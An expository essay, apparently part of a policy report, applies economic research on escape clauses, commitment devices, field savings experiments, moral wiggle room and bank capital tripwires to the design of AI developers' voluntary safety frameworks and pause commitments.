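Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, studied this difficulty in central banking. Suppose a bank has a private forecast that people will want to hold more money next year. It should then print more, which will not cause inflation. But a bank that wants to break its inflation promise would also print more, and people who cannot see the forecast do not know whether to punish it. Punishing every increase would also punish honest banks, while excusing every increase that comes with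 a forecast would let a dishonest bank make one up. Outsiders face much the same problem when an AI developer's test results are private.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked how much freedom someone should keep if they expect both useful private information and temptation. They used the example of a person who divides a sum between spending now, *c*, and saving for later, *k*. The person will learn a number θ that measures how much they need money now, and nobody else can observe it. Beforehand, the person wants to maximise

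θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*)

where *U* and *W* measure satisfaction now and later. When the time comes, they instead maximise

θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*)

where β is between 0 and 1, and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend. The person can decide in advance which choices of *c* and *k* to rule out. If β were 1, they should rule out nothing. If θ never varied, they should settle the exact amount beforehand. When θ varies within limits and there is some temptation, Amador and colleagues proved that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, which amounts to a cap on spending.

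The cap helps because a tempted person with need θ spends as an untempted person with need θ/β would. Suppose that all needs between 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely and β is 0.8. Someone with a need of 1.3 will spend as if it were 1.3/0.8, or about 1.63, although no real need exceeds 1.5. Spending that much is never justified, so a cap can rule it out without loss. Under these assumptions, the best cap limits spending in half of all cases. It does so in about 27 percent of cases if temptation is weaker (β = 0.9) and in about 86 percent if it is stronger (β = 0.6). If β is 0.5 or below, the person should have no discretion.

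A simple cap is the best possible arrangement only if large needs do not become rare too abruptly. In terms of *f*, the probability density of θ, the condition is

θ*f*′(θ)/*f*(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

for all needs up to the point where the cap starts to bind. If this fails, a more complicated rule does better, for instance one that also forbids some middling amounts. In some such cases the best rule even includes a pure waste of resources, which deters people from exaggerating their needs.

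Amador and colleagues also applied the result to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe examined the choice between rules and discretion for a government that means well but cannot keep to its plans. Halac and Yared extended the analysis to governments whose shocks persist over time. They noted that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency, so some discretion may be best.

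In a safety framework, a cap on discretion would be a minimum set of safeguards. The developer would promise never to release a dangerous model without them and would use its judgment about adding more, just as a saver can save more than the minimum. Commercial pressure mostly pushes a developer towards too little caution, so there is much less reason to restrict its freedom to be stricter.

A cap still applies in extreme cases, whereas an escape clause lifts the rule, and the two suit different kinds of decision. A saver who reaches the cap can still spend a good deal, but a developer that must either pause or continue has no middle course, so the invocation cost has to separate the cases where pausing is unusually expensive from the ordinary ones. If the developer could limit a release to a few vetted customers, or train more slowly, a floor might work better than an exception.

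### Exceptions that keep an agreement alive

Nearly every international trade agreement lets governments suspend their obligations under some conditions. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explained this with a model of two governments that agree to keep tariffs low. Each is tempted to raise its own tariffs, as in the earlier game between developers A and B, but here the game repeats every period. Pressure from domestic firms varies unpredictably, so an agreement that has been easy to keep for years may suddenly become very hard to keep.

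Without an exception, the governments cooperate only because any breach would end cooperation for good. That threat has to outweigh the largest temptation that could ever arise. Cooperation therefore requires

δ > *B*/(*P* − *N* + *B*)

where δ is the weight a government gives to the next period relative to this one, *P* and *N* are its average payoffs when both cooperate and when neither does, and *B* is the most it could gain from a single breach. Suppose *P* − *N* is 3. If the largest possible temptation is 2, cooperation needs a δ above 0.4. If a rare crisis could raise the temptation to 12, it needs a δ above 0.8, even if the crisis never comes.

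An escape clause lets a government raise tariffs for one period, pay a visible penalty and then return to the agreement. A government uses the clause only when its gain from raising tariffs would exceed the penalty. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government in a crisis leaves the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner found that, with the right penalty, both governments do at least as well as they would without an escape clause. A government pays willingly because it wants the others to keep cooperating, so the institution only has to verify the payment and tell everyone.

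Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, also studied the trade escape clause. They assumed that only the government itself knows how much political pressure it faces, and that no outside authority can enforce the agreement. An AI developer with a voluntary framework is in a similar position, since only its executives know how much they want to launch and nobody can force them to pause.

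Rosendorff and Milner also argued that exceptions make agreements easier to reach. Suppose the expensive pause in the developer's example costs 70 instead of 30. A promise without exceptions is then worth −1, so the company will not make it. With an exception costing 10, the promise is still worth 3.4, because the company never makes the expensive pause. The public gets a pause in 80 percent of the cases that call for one, instead of in none. However, a company can exaggerate by claiming that it would never accept a strict promise, and outsiders who believe it may settle for an exception they did not need to grant.

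### Exceptions that bring on the crisis they are for

Even an exception with a well-chosen penalty for using it can fail if people expect the promiser to use it. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) considered a government that fixes its exchange rate but may devalue in an emergency, though doing so hurts it politically. Workers agree wages in advance. If they expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages to offset higher prices. High wages then cause unemployment, which makes a devaluation more attractive. The same government might therefore devalue only because people expected it to.

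In simplified notation, the government devalues when

(*e* + *s* + *u*)² > *C*

where *e* is the devaluation that people expected, *s* is a chronic shortfall in employment, *u* is the latest economic shock and *C* reflects the political cost of devaluing. Expected devaluation enters the formula in the same way as the shock, so fear alone can push the government over the limit in a fairly normal year.

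Obstfeld calculated the loss to society in several cases, on a scale where 0 is the best result any binding rule could achieve. In one case, a permanently fixed exchange rate scored 1. An exception with the ideal political penalty scored 0.867 if people expected the government to use it rarely. But two other sets of expectations could also be self-fulfilling with the same penalty, and they scored 2.402 and 3.291. In the worse of these, the government devalued nearly every time, and the loss was almost as large as the 3.359 under complete discretion. When the government had less reason to break its promise and was less willing to give in to expectations, only one outcome was possible, and the exception beat both a fixed rate and complete discretion. Obstfeld concluded that the right penalty is necessary but not sufficient.

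Expectations could trap a developer in much the same way. Suppose the developer loses 5 from an ordinary pause if rivals expect it to pause, but 12 if they expect it to continue, because they then speed up work on their own models. With an invocation cost of 10, either expectation can fulfill itself. If rivals expect a pause, the developer pauses in ordinary cases and the promise is worth 3.4. If they expect it to continue, it uses the exception and the promise is worth −5. Raising the invocation cost to 13 removes the bad outcome, because the developer then loses less by pausing whatever rivals expect. The promise is then worth 3.1, barely more than it would be with no exception.

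A competitor clause carries a further risk because rivals can create the conditions that trigger it. If they expect the developer to continue, they may skip safeguards to keep up, and the developer can then truthfully say that its rivals lack comparable safeguards. Pressure can also come from inside the company. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* treats political pressure as partly a result of the trade agreement itself, whereas most studies take it as given, and applies this idea to the escape clause. Similarly, if an AI company's framework has an exception, the staff responsible for a launch have a reason to spend months building the case that the company's situation is exceptional, which they would otherwise have little reason to argue.

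Some escape clauses may stabilise expectations. In *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, Christiano and Takahashi (2019) studied a central bank that sets interest rates by a fixed formula. They found that adding a suitable escape clause ruled out undesirable outcomes that the formula alone allowed. They acknowledged that earlier work had reached a sharply different conclusion. The prospect of a policy change can discourage people from acting on bad expectations. But a competitor clause that relaxes a developer's safeguards when rivals misbehave gives those rivals no comparable reason to behave well.

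### How discretion moves to the softest part of the text

A promise can have no exceptions but still let the developer decide whether a model has reached the threshold. The developer can then shade the finding by reading an unclear result in its own favour. Suppose that shading lowers its payoff by 4, through effort, bad conscience and the risk of a leak. Even an ordinary pause lowers its payoff by 5, so the developer shades the finding every time and the strict response never applies. Outsiders foresee this, so the promise is worth −2, the same as a promise with an exception that lowers the developer's payoff by 4 when used.

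The strictness of a framework depends on the least burdensome way around it, whether that is the definition of the threshold, the finding, the choice of response, an exception or an amendment. Suppose the burden on the developer is 4 for shading the finding, 7 for amending the policy and 10 for using an exception. The developer will shade the finding, so adding the exception makes no difference. If better tests raise the burden of shading to 12, amendment becomes the least burdensome way out. Making amendment harder would then do more good than tightening the tests further.

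A shaded finding also does more harm to the public than an open exception. When a developer uses an exception, outsiders learn that its model is dangerous and its safeguards are not ready, so regulators can respond and customers can take precautions. A developer that shades a finding tells them that the model is safe. If both choices were equally bad for the developer, its own losses would not reflect this difference in public harm.

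Governments have similarly avoided the official escape clause in trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that countries invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. From 1970 onwards, they used antidumping rules more than 2,000 times. These rules let them impose duties on unfairly cheap imports without paying compensation. Importing countries also pressed exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily".

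Other researchers had argued that the difference arose in the United States because escape clause petitions were less likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner replied that officials rejected these petitions because granting them was costly. The counts can't show which explanation is right, since dumping is also a separate complaint with its own legal test. But GATT negotiators acted as if cost mattered. They banned voluntary export restraints and suspended the right to retaliate for the first three years a country used the escape clause, so that countries would use the official exception instead of its substitutes.

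A framework could likewise encourage honest findings by requiring a less costly response. If the response were extra safeguards costing 3, the developer in the example would adopt them rather than shade the finding at a cost of 4. If outsiders valued those safeguards half as much as a pause, the promise would be worth 2.5, compared with −2 for the promise to pause. The pressure Anthropic described on its own threshold findings is a reason both to soften the response and to make shading harder. Suppose shading costs 4 because it carries a one-in-five chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the developer 20. If outside examiners raised that chance to three in five, shading would cost 12 on average. The developer would then pause in ordinary cases and openly use the exception, at a cost of 10, in expensive ones, so the promise would again be worth 3.4.

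### Four conditions for a workable exception

An exception does the least damage if it depends on circumstances that outsiders can check. When outsiders can always recognise an expensive pause, the promise is worth 4.4 and the exception needs no invocation cost. But checks are never perfect. If the developer can pass off a share *m* of ordinary cases as expensive ones, the promise is worth 4.4 × (1 − *m*). Once *m* exceeds about 32 percent, the developer would do better with no exception. The exception's wording affects *m*. Anyone can check whether a rival has released a model that scores above a given mark on a public test, but few people outside the rival company can tell whether it has "comparable safeguards".

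When outsiders cannot check the circumstances well, the exception needs a high enough invocation cost. In the example, it must be more than 5 and less than 14. Obstfeld stressed that the policymaker must bear the cost personally, since a cost to society does not change the policymaker's choice in the right way. Similarly, a fine that shareholders pay may not deter an executive whose bonus depends on the launch. The requirement in METR's early proposal that a developer publicly admit its work is no longer safe might deter executives more, if they expect to lose customers or face an investigation.

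Both safeguards fail if the developer decides whether the conditions hold, so the framework needs **a judge other than the developer**. In the United States, Rosendorff and Milner explain, the president may grant an industry relief from imports only after the International Trade Commission investigates whether they have seriously injured it. Under the postwar Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country needed the International Monetary Fund's approval to devalue its currency by more than about 10 percent. It could devalue to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", but even economists could not agree on what that meant, and Rosendorff and Milner thought this vagueness led countries to use the exception often. An outside judge therefore still needs a clear question. For an AI threshold, the judge must also have access to the model, because someone who sees only the results the developer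 chooses can do little to prevent shading.

Finally, the framework needs **a delay before amendments take effect**. If the developer could rewrite its promise immediately and doing so lowered its payoff by 2, it would rewrite the promise whenever it reached the threshold unprepared, and the promise would be worth −1. Amador and colleagues showed that a saver can achieve the best cap by putting money into an account that allows no early withdrawals. A delay like the one Kydland and Prescott proposed locks in a developer's rule in the same way. Some arms control treaties also allow countries to withdraw only after giving notice. The delay has to be longer than the developer can see ahead, because a company that expects to reach a threshold in nine months can get around a six-month delay by filing its amendment now. Amendments that make the policy stricter can take effect immediately.

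A narrow exception could let an outside judge suspend a faulty test during the delay, which would be safer than a general power to amend. All four conditions matter because a developer under pressure will look for whichever one the framework does not meet.

### Where the models fit AI poorly

Several of these results assume that the parties will deal with each other repeatedly. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments accept the penalty for using an exception because they want to keep trading with each other. A developer near the end of a race has less reason to accept one, and if its model causes a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to collect it. The penalty would then have to be imposed before the release. For example, the developer could deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit it if it used the exception.

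The example also assumes that outsiders value every expected pause equally. But pauses may cost developers the most in close races, which may also be when a release is most dangerous. Suppose that half of the danger lies in the 20 percent of cases where a pause costs 30. An exception for those cases would remove half of what outsiders wanted from the promise, so they would value the promise with the exception at 4 instead of 6.4. With an invocation cost of 10, that promise would be worth 1 to the developer, compared with 3 for the strict promise. At that invocation cost, the promise with the exception is worth more to the developer than the strict one only if the excepted cases contain less than a quarter of the danger.

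Harm to the public can change whether the exception is better than the strict promise, even if the danger is spread evenly. The exception costing 10 gains the developer 0.4 compared with the strict promise, but adds a 10 percent chance that the developer will continue without adequate safeguards. If each such decision did more than 4 units of expected harm to people who have no say in the promise, the exception would do more harm than good overall. A catastrophe would do far more harm than that, so the argument for the exception would be strongest where the developer would otherwise refuse to promise anything.

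The hardest assumption to defend is that everyone knows the odds. In the model of Amador and colleagues, the best amount of discretion can depend entirely on how common extreme needs are. In one example, where β is again 0.8 but needs have no upper limit, the best rule is to allow complete freedom if each doubling of the need makes it 16 times rarer, and none if each doubling makes it 64 times rarer. For a developer, an extreme need might be a hostile state close to building its own dangerous system. Nobody has a record of such emergencies from which to estimate how rare they are.

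Flood and Isard's argument for some discretion applies most directly to this kind of ignorance, since no drafter can list every emergency in advance. But an exception for unforeseen emergencies cannot name circumstances for outsiders to check, so it has to rely much more on an independent judge and a high penalty for invoking it. Obstfeld warned that ignorance also makes it hard to set the right penalty, which is a reason to set it high.

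## Experiments on strict and loose commitments

The models assume that people who make a promise know roughly how tempted they will be to break it. Field experiments with savers and smokers test that assumption with real money, and some compare strict and loose versions of the same promise. Laboratory experiments show how people behave when unclear facts or wording give them an excuse.

### A locked account and a smoker's deposit

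Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a savings account that barred clients from withdrawing money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. They worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao, and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. The bank then offered the account to 710 of them. Although the account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one, 202 people (28 percent) opened it.

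After a year, average savings in the group assigned to the locked-account offer, including people who declined it, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group. That was about 81 percent of what clients had saved at the start. Some of the gain may have come from the bank's sales visit, because a third group, which was only visited and encouraged to save, also saved somewhat more than the control group. Average savings rose by 288 pesos more in the offer group than in the visit-only group, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Clients in the offer group were still about 6 percentage points more likely than those in the visit-only group to have increased their savings at all, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

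Half of the accounts never received a deposit after the opening one of 100 pesos. Dupas and Robinson (2013) report in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* that the average gain shrank to 33 percent after two and a half years and was no longer statistically significant. Clients who reached their goal seemed content, since nearly all of them chose to lock up their savings again.

The locked account also let clients withdraw early after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if they brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or a letter from a local official. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. They meet two of the conditions for a workable exception, because outsiders can check the circumstances and somebody other than the saver decides. But the experiment was a weak test of them, since few people would fetch a document to withdraw 100 pesos.

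Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher promise with the same bank. They recruited 2,000 smokers, and the bank offered 781 of them a contract to quit. Those who signed deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it all to charity if they failed or did not turn up. Only 83 people (11 percent) signed. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and 66 percent of them failed the test.

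Six months after the contracts ended, when nobody had money at stake any more, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone it could find. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on what the researchers assumed about people who took no test. This effect is large for smoking, since only about 9 to 15 percent of the control group had quit.

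The contract may not explain all of this. In the largest wave of the experiment, 11.5 percent of the people offered the contract passed the surprise test, compared with 8.5 percent of the control group, counting everyone without a test result as a smoker. But only 49 of the 515 people offered the contract signed it, and about nine of those passed. Even if none of the nine would have quit without the contract, they account for less than 2 points of the 3-point difference. The rest is either chance or an effect of the offer on people who turned it down, a possibility that Giné and colleagues also raised. They disclosed that Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts online and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

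The smokers' contract had a very clear threshold, since only a reading of zero counted as a pass, but it still produced a case that nobody had planned for. A few test strips turned blue, a colour that was not on the scale, probably because the people tested were taking a tuberculosis drug. The researchers counted these results as failures, but the bank refunded the one contract holder affected. The bank could use its judgment without raising much suspicion because forfeited deposits went to charity, so it gained nothing either way.

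### When the looser version did better

Dupas and Robinson compared strict and loose savings devices in rural Kenya. They followed 771 members of 113 savings clubs for a year. At a meeting of each club, including the control clubs, the study team encouraged members to save for a health goal, such as a mosquito net. Some members received a Safe Box, a metal box with a padlock and a key. Others received a Lockbox, the same box without the key. A programme officer kept the key and, once the saver had enough money, met them at the shop to open the box.

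Two other devices relied on the club. Members with a Health Savings Account gave money to the club's treasurer, who was supposed to release it only for medical needs. Members of a Health Pot all paid in at each meeting and took turns receiving the agreed health product. The table shows how each device changed the outcomes after a year, compared with a control group. The control group spent 258 shillings (about $3.40) on preventive health products, and 34 percent of the group reached their goal.

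| Device | Who controlled the money | Change in preventive spending | Change in share reaching their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Box | The saver | +169 shillings | +14 points |
| Lockbox | A programme officer | +58 shillings (not significant) | −3 points (not significant) |
| Health Pot | The club | +331 shillings | +13 points |
| Health Savings Account | The club's treasurer | +18 shillings (not significant) | +4 points (not significant) |

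Surprisingly, savers did better with the box they could open whenever they liked than with the one they could not. The difference in spending between the two boxes could be due to chance, but the 17-percentage-point difference in the share of people who reached their goal probably is not. However, people chose their goals after they knew which device they would get, which weakens the second comparison.

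Similar shares of people used the two boxes, but Safe Box users kept more money in theirs. After a year, 71 percent of those offered a Safe Box had money in it, compared with 66 percent for the Lockbox. Among people who used their boxes, the average Safe Box held 634 shillings after six months and the average Lockbox held 321. Dupas and Robinson concluded that people were reluctant to lock money away for a mosquito net when they might need it for a doctor.

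The Health Savings Account supports this explanation. It also restricted withdrawals but allowed them for the emergencies that people feared most, and people seem to have accepted the restriction because of that exception. In the control group, 31 percent had recently been unable to afford a treatment that someone in the household needed, and the account reduced that share by about 12 percentage points.

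The Safe Box worked even though nothing stopped savers from spending the money on something else. Interviews suggest that naming a purpose made it easier to refuse requests for money. Safe Box owners rated whether they would have to give money to somebody who asked, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Their average answer was 2.7 for cash in hand and 4.3 for money in the box.

The label did not help everyone. About 16 percent of the sample were present-biased, the pattern Strotz described, meaning they were more impatient about choices between now and next month than about the same choices a month later. Neither the Safe Box nor the Lockbox measurably helped these people. They appeared to gain from the Health Pot, where other members expected a payment at every meeting, but the estimate was too imprecise to confirm this. The Lockbox seemed to help people who had recently given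 money to friends or relatives and received none, but the Safe Box helped them about as much. These comparisons are only suggestive because they rest on at most a few dozen people for each device.

*Loose knots* (Karlan and Linden, 2025) found a similar advantage for a looser commitment among schoolchildren in Uganda. The experiment covered 136 primary schools, according to *Karlan and Linden (2014) on Savings for Education in Uganda* (2015), a blog summary of an earlier version of the paper. Children saved for school expenses in one of two accounts. The strict account paid out vouchers for school supplies only, while the loose one paid out cash.

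Children saved more in the loose account, which paid out in cash. When the programme also reached out to parents, the loose account increased spending on school supplies and raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The strict account brought no such improvement, and neither account had a detectable effect on attendance or enrolment. Because the test scores improved when adults at home knew what the money was for, the result is weak evidence for leaving people entirely alone to keep their commitments.

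### More takers and fewer bad promises

A looser promise can achieve more than a strict one by attracting more people, even if it changes each person's behaviour less. Suppose that, of 100 people, 10 accept a strict promise and five of them change their behaviour because of it. If 70 accept a looser promise, it does as well if one in 14 of them changes. The Kenyan and Ugandan results also suggest that people may join a strict scheme and then put little into it.

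Strict commitments also do more harm when people misjudge themselves. About two thirds of the smokers who signed contracts lost their deposits. They limited their losses by depositing less, an average of 277 pesos compared with 1,080 for those who passed. A saver who chose an unrealistic goal for a Safe Box lost nothing, because the money was still there.

But loosening a promise does not always make it safer for the person who makes it. In *When Commitment Fails*, John worked with another Philippine bank on an account that committed clients to regular instalments and let them choose their own penalty for defaulting. Innovations for Poverty Action's 2014 summary of the same title reports large increases in savings on average. However, many clients defaulted and paid the penalty. They had overestimated their self-control and chosen penalties too low to make them save.

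In the earlier example, the developer with an invocation cost of 4 suffered the same kind of loss because the penalty was too low to change its decision. If executives also underestimate how much they will want to release a model, they will tend to choose penalties that are embarrassing but too small to stop them from releasing it.

### Moral wiggle room

In all these experiments, the saver or smoker had the most to gain or lose. Releasing a dangerous model puts other people at risk, so experiments in which one person's choice affects another are more relevant to how a developer might use vague wording.

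Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, studied a simple version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money both players get. In one condition, the first player chooses between 6 for themselves and 1 for the other player, or 5 each. Many people give up the extra unit to be fair. In another condition, the first player sees their own payoffs of 6 and 5 but not the other player's. The choice that pays them 6 might leave the other player with 1, or it might be better for both. They can find out at no cost by clicking a button.

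Dana and colleagues found significantly less generous behaviour when players could leave the consequences of their choice uncertain. Players who cared about the other player's payoff would click to see it, since the information is free and might change their decision. People were also less generous when the player who received the money could not be sure how the first player's actions had led to the result. Some of the fairness in the ordinary game therefore seems to come from people not wanting to look selfish, to themselves or to others.

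Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure and controls for other explanations. They confirmed that players chose to stay ignorant when they could, and that fair behaviour then declined.

For an AI developer, not running a test is like leaving the button alone. A company that knows its model can help a novice build a weapon must either hold it back or knowingly put people at risk, but if it has run only a few undemanding tests, it can release the same model and believe that it is probably safe. If its framework requires "appropriate" testing, it can do this without breaking a rule or lying. In the theoretical example, shading the findings costs the developer 4, partly through bad conscience. The experiments suggest that bad conscience adds much less to that cost if the developer can avoid learning the unwelcome fact.

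A rule that only requires a company to act responsibly on what it knows would give the company a reason to avoid learning more. A framework can remove this incentive by setting the tests and their dates in advance and treating a missing result as a crossed threshold.

### Vague messages

Vague wording can also hide facts that the speaker knows. In *Hiding an inconvenient truth*, Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters designed a game to study when people would rather be vague or lie than tell the truth. Two players, a leader and then a follower, decide whether to contribute to a shared project, and only the leader knows whether its value is low, intermediate or high. If the value is intermediate, each would rather let the other contribute, which is a collective action problem like the one between developers A and B.

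If the leader cannot speak, the follower sees only whether the leader has contributed. A contribution could mean that the project's value is high, so the follower contributes too, and the project succeeds even when its value is intermediate. If the leader can describe the project, honestly reporting an intermediate value would lead the follower to keep their money. The leader therefore has a reason to exaggerate or to say something vaguer, such as that the project is worth supporting. The leader may feel less guilty about a vague statement than a lie, since it can mislead without being false.

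A careful follower should be suspicious of vagueness, because a leader with a high value to report has every reason to state it precisely. Vagueness therefore works best on people who take it at face value. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) point out in *Spin Doctors*, an experiment on vague disclosure, that bad news is often worded vaguely. Readers of a safety framework could reason the same way, because a developer that knows precisely what it will do when a model reaches a threshold can easily say so and be believed more readily.

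The comparison fails when the developer is unsure. The leader in the game knows the exact value, but a company writing about models two years away may not know which safeguards will work, and its vague wording may honestly reflect that. A phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" is more suspicious when it refers to a model the company has already tested than to one that does not exist yet.

In the game's intermediate case, both players end up better off if the follower does not learn the truth, which complicates the argument for full disclosure. Similarly, rivals might keep matching a developer's restraint because they cannot tell how weak its promise is. Clearer wording would expose the weakness and could end the restraint. But this benefit lasts only while rivals misread the promise, and regulators who misread it in the same way might delay binding rules.

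### From savers to companies

The field experiments and the laboratory games gave people discretion over different parts of a decision. In Kenya and Uganda, people using the looser devices had more freedom over how to use their savings, but anyone could still count the money and see whether it had bought a net or a schoolbook. In the wiggle room games, people could avoid finding out whether their choice hurt anyone. The results suggest that discretion weakens a safety framework less when it covers the required response than when it covers the tests and the judgment of whether a threshold has been crossed. This hypothesis is plausible but untested, because the studies differ in many other ways.

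It also matters who controls the commitment. The Philippine bank decided whether a client could withdraw money or had passed the smoking test, and in Kenya a programme officer opened the Lockbox. A developer with a voluntary framework controls its own commitment, like a saver who holds the key to a Safe Box. Safe Box savers did benefit from naming a purpose for their money, and a published framework could similarly help by giving safety staff something to cite when colleagues or investors press for an early release. But the label had no measurable effect on present-biased savers, who most resemble a company whose priorities change as a launch approaches.

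A board could act as the programme officer if it does not share the executives' temptation, but directors who represent investors in the next model may well share it. A company's equivalent of the lock would be a body that investors can neither appoint nor dismiss. The Kenyan results do not show that outside pressure makes such a lock necessary, since savers who gave money to friends and relatives gained about as much from the Safe Box as from the Lockbox.

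The argument from take-up applies only partly to AI companies. Looser terms might persuade more of them to sign, which helps if signing changes what they do. But people who accept a commitment differ from those who decline it. Among the smokers who received the offer, 86 percent of those who signed already wanted to quit at some point, compared with 72 percent of those who did not sign. Companies that adopt a strict framework may likewise have already been more cautious, in which case comparing them with companies that refused would exaggerate the framework's effect.

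The savings experiments measured whether a commitment helped the person who made it, and nobody else gave anything up in reliance on it. In the developer's example, most of the commitment's value comes from how other people respond. A Kenyan farmer who opens the metal box to pay a doctor loses the mosquito net and gains the treatment, but when a developer departs from its promise, the people who relied on it bear much of the risk and may get nothing in return. The good results for loose devices are therefore weak evidence of how far outsiders can rely on a loose promise.

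Peer pressure also works differently among rivals. The Health Pot had the largest effect of the four Kenyan devices on preventive spending, perhaps because members made small payments in front of people they knew. It also gave most members their product sooner than they could have bought it alone, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. AI companies could try something similar by reporting to each other on safety tests every few months, which would require less of them at any one time than a single long pause. But club members lose when one of them stops paying, whereas an AI company may gain customers when a rival stops training.

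It is hard to say whether companies would use wiggle room more or less than individuals do. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* observes that people find it much easier to hold on to a biased belief when all their peers share it. Staff who have spent a year on a model, and whose pay depends on its launch, may find it easy to agree that a worrying test was unrealistic. But a company keeps records, and any employee who disagrees can tell a journalist or a regulator, whereas a laboratory player who doesn't press the button has no colleague who might press it instead.

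## Threshold rules and escape clauses in banking, monetary policy and public budgets

The savers and smokers in the experiments had a few hundred pesos at stake and mostly hurt only themselves if they failed. Officials who apply threshold rules can cost other people billions and often face heavy pressure to make an exception. Since 1991, US law has required bank supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. In August 2013, the Bank of England tied its interest rate to unemployment, with three exceptions. The European Union has limited its members' budget deficits since the 1990s and has widened the exceptions several times.

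### Making supervisors act on failing banks

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first. If a US bank's capital runs out, a deposit insurance fund run by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has to repay insured depositors. A supervisor may still let a failing bank stay open, which economists call forbearance, because closing it causes an immediate loss and a public row, and the bank might recover if given time. But owners with almost nothing left to lose may gamble on risky loans, because the fund bears most of the loss if the loans go bad.

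GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, examined 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, supervision did not improve the bank's capital or correct the underlying problems. Supervisors had wide discretion over which measures to use and generally preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO judged that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used their strongest powers, although those banks may have differed in other ways. GAO called for a "tripwire" system, in which specific unsafe practices would oblige supervisors to respond. Karnofsky later used the same word for AI thresholds.

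Congress passed such a system, called prompt corrective action, in December 1991. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), which assessed the system after the financial crisis, gives the capital levels that applied at the time. The risk-based ratios count riskier assets more heavily, while the leverage ratio treats all assets alike. Tier 1 is a narrow definition of capital, mainly the owners' equity.

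| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 risk-based capital | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

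A bank's weakest ratio determines its category. For example, a growing bank with ratios of 9, 6 and 3.5 percent is undercapitalized because its leverage ratio is below 4 percent.

Under the U.S. Code, an undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital, and the supervisor has about 60 days to rule on it. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank may not grow, and it needs special permission to open branches or start new lines of business. If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalized, the supervisor must take at least one measure from a list, such as ordering it to sell new shares, capping the interest it pays or dismissing its directors. The supervisor generally must close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days.

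The law still leaves supervisors considerable discretion. They set most of the capital levels themselves, although the critical level cannot be lower than 2 percent. They can also take any other action they think would work better than the listed measures. Much of their remaining discretion only lets them be stricter. They can impose the tougher measures on a bank that is merely undercapitalized, or move a bank to a lower category for unsafe practices after offering it a hearing. This resembles the best savings rule in Amador and colleagues' model, which sets a minimum and lets the saver save more.

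Congress also wrote a companion rule, section 39, for problems with management, pay, asset quality and earnings that appear before capital falls. The standards for asset quality and earnings were originally going to be numerical, but in 1994 Congress gave supervisors considerable flexibility over how and when to use their section 39 powers. GAO concluded that this left them with about as much discretion as they had before the 1991 reform. Supervisors therefore entered the 2008 crisis with a strict rule for capital and a loose one for earlier warning signs.

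### What the capital rule did in the 2008 crisis

GAO counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed and 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period. Another 46 closed or merged with little or no loss to the insurance fund. Only 30, about one in 20, were open, no longer undercapitalized and not on the problem list.

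The fund lost money on all 270 failures, although a main purpose of the rule was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without falling into the three lowest categories, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through the procedure lowered losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The fund fell from $50.7 billion in early 2007 to a deficit of $20.9 billion at the end of 2009.

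The supervisors' own inspectors general, at the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, judged officials' conduct more favorably. Their *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011) concluded that supervisors had generally kept the commitment by applying the capital rule as the law required, and that they had closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly. It also found that the rule had limited forbearance and helped stop troubled banks from gambling to restore their capital.

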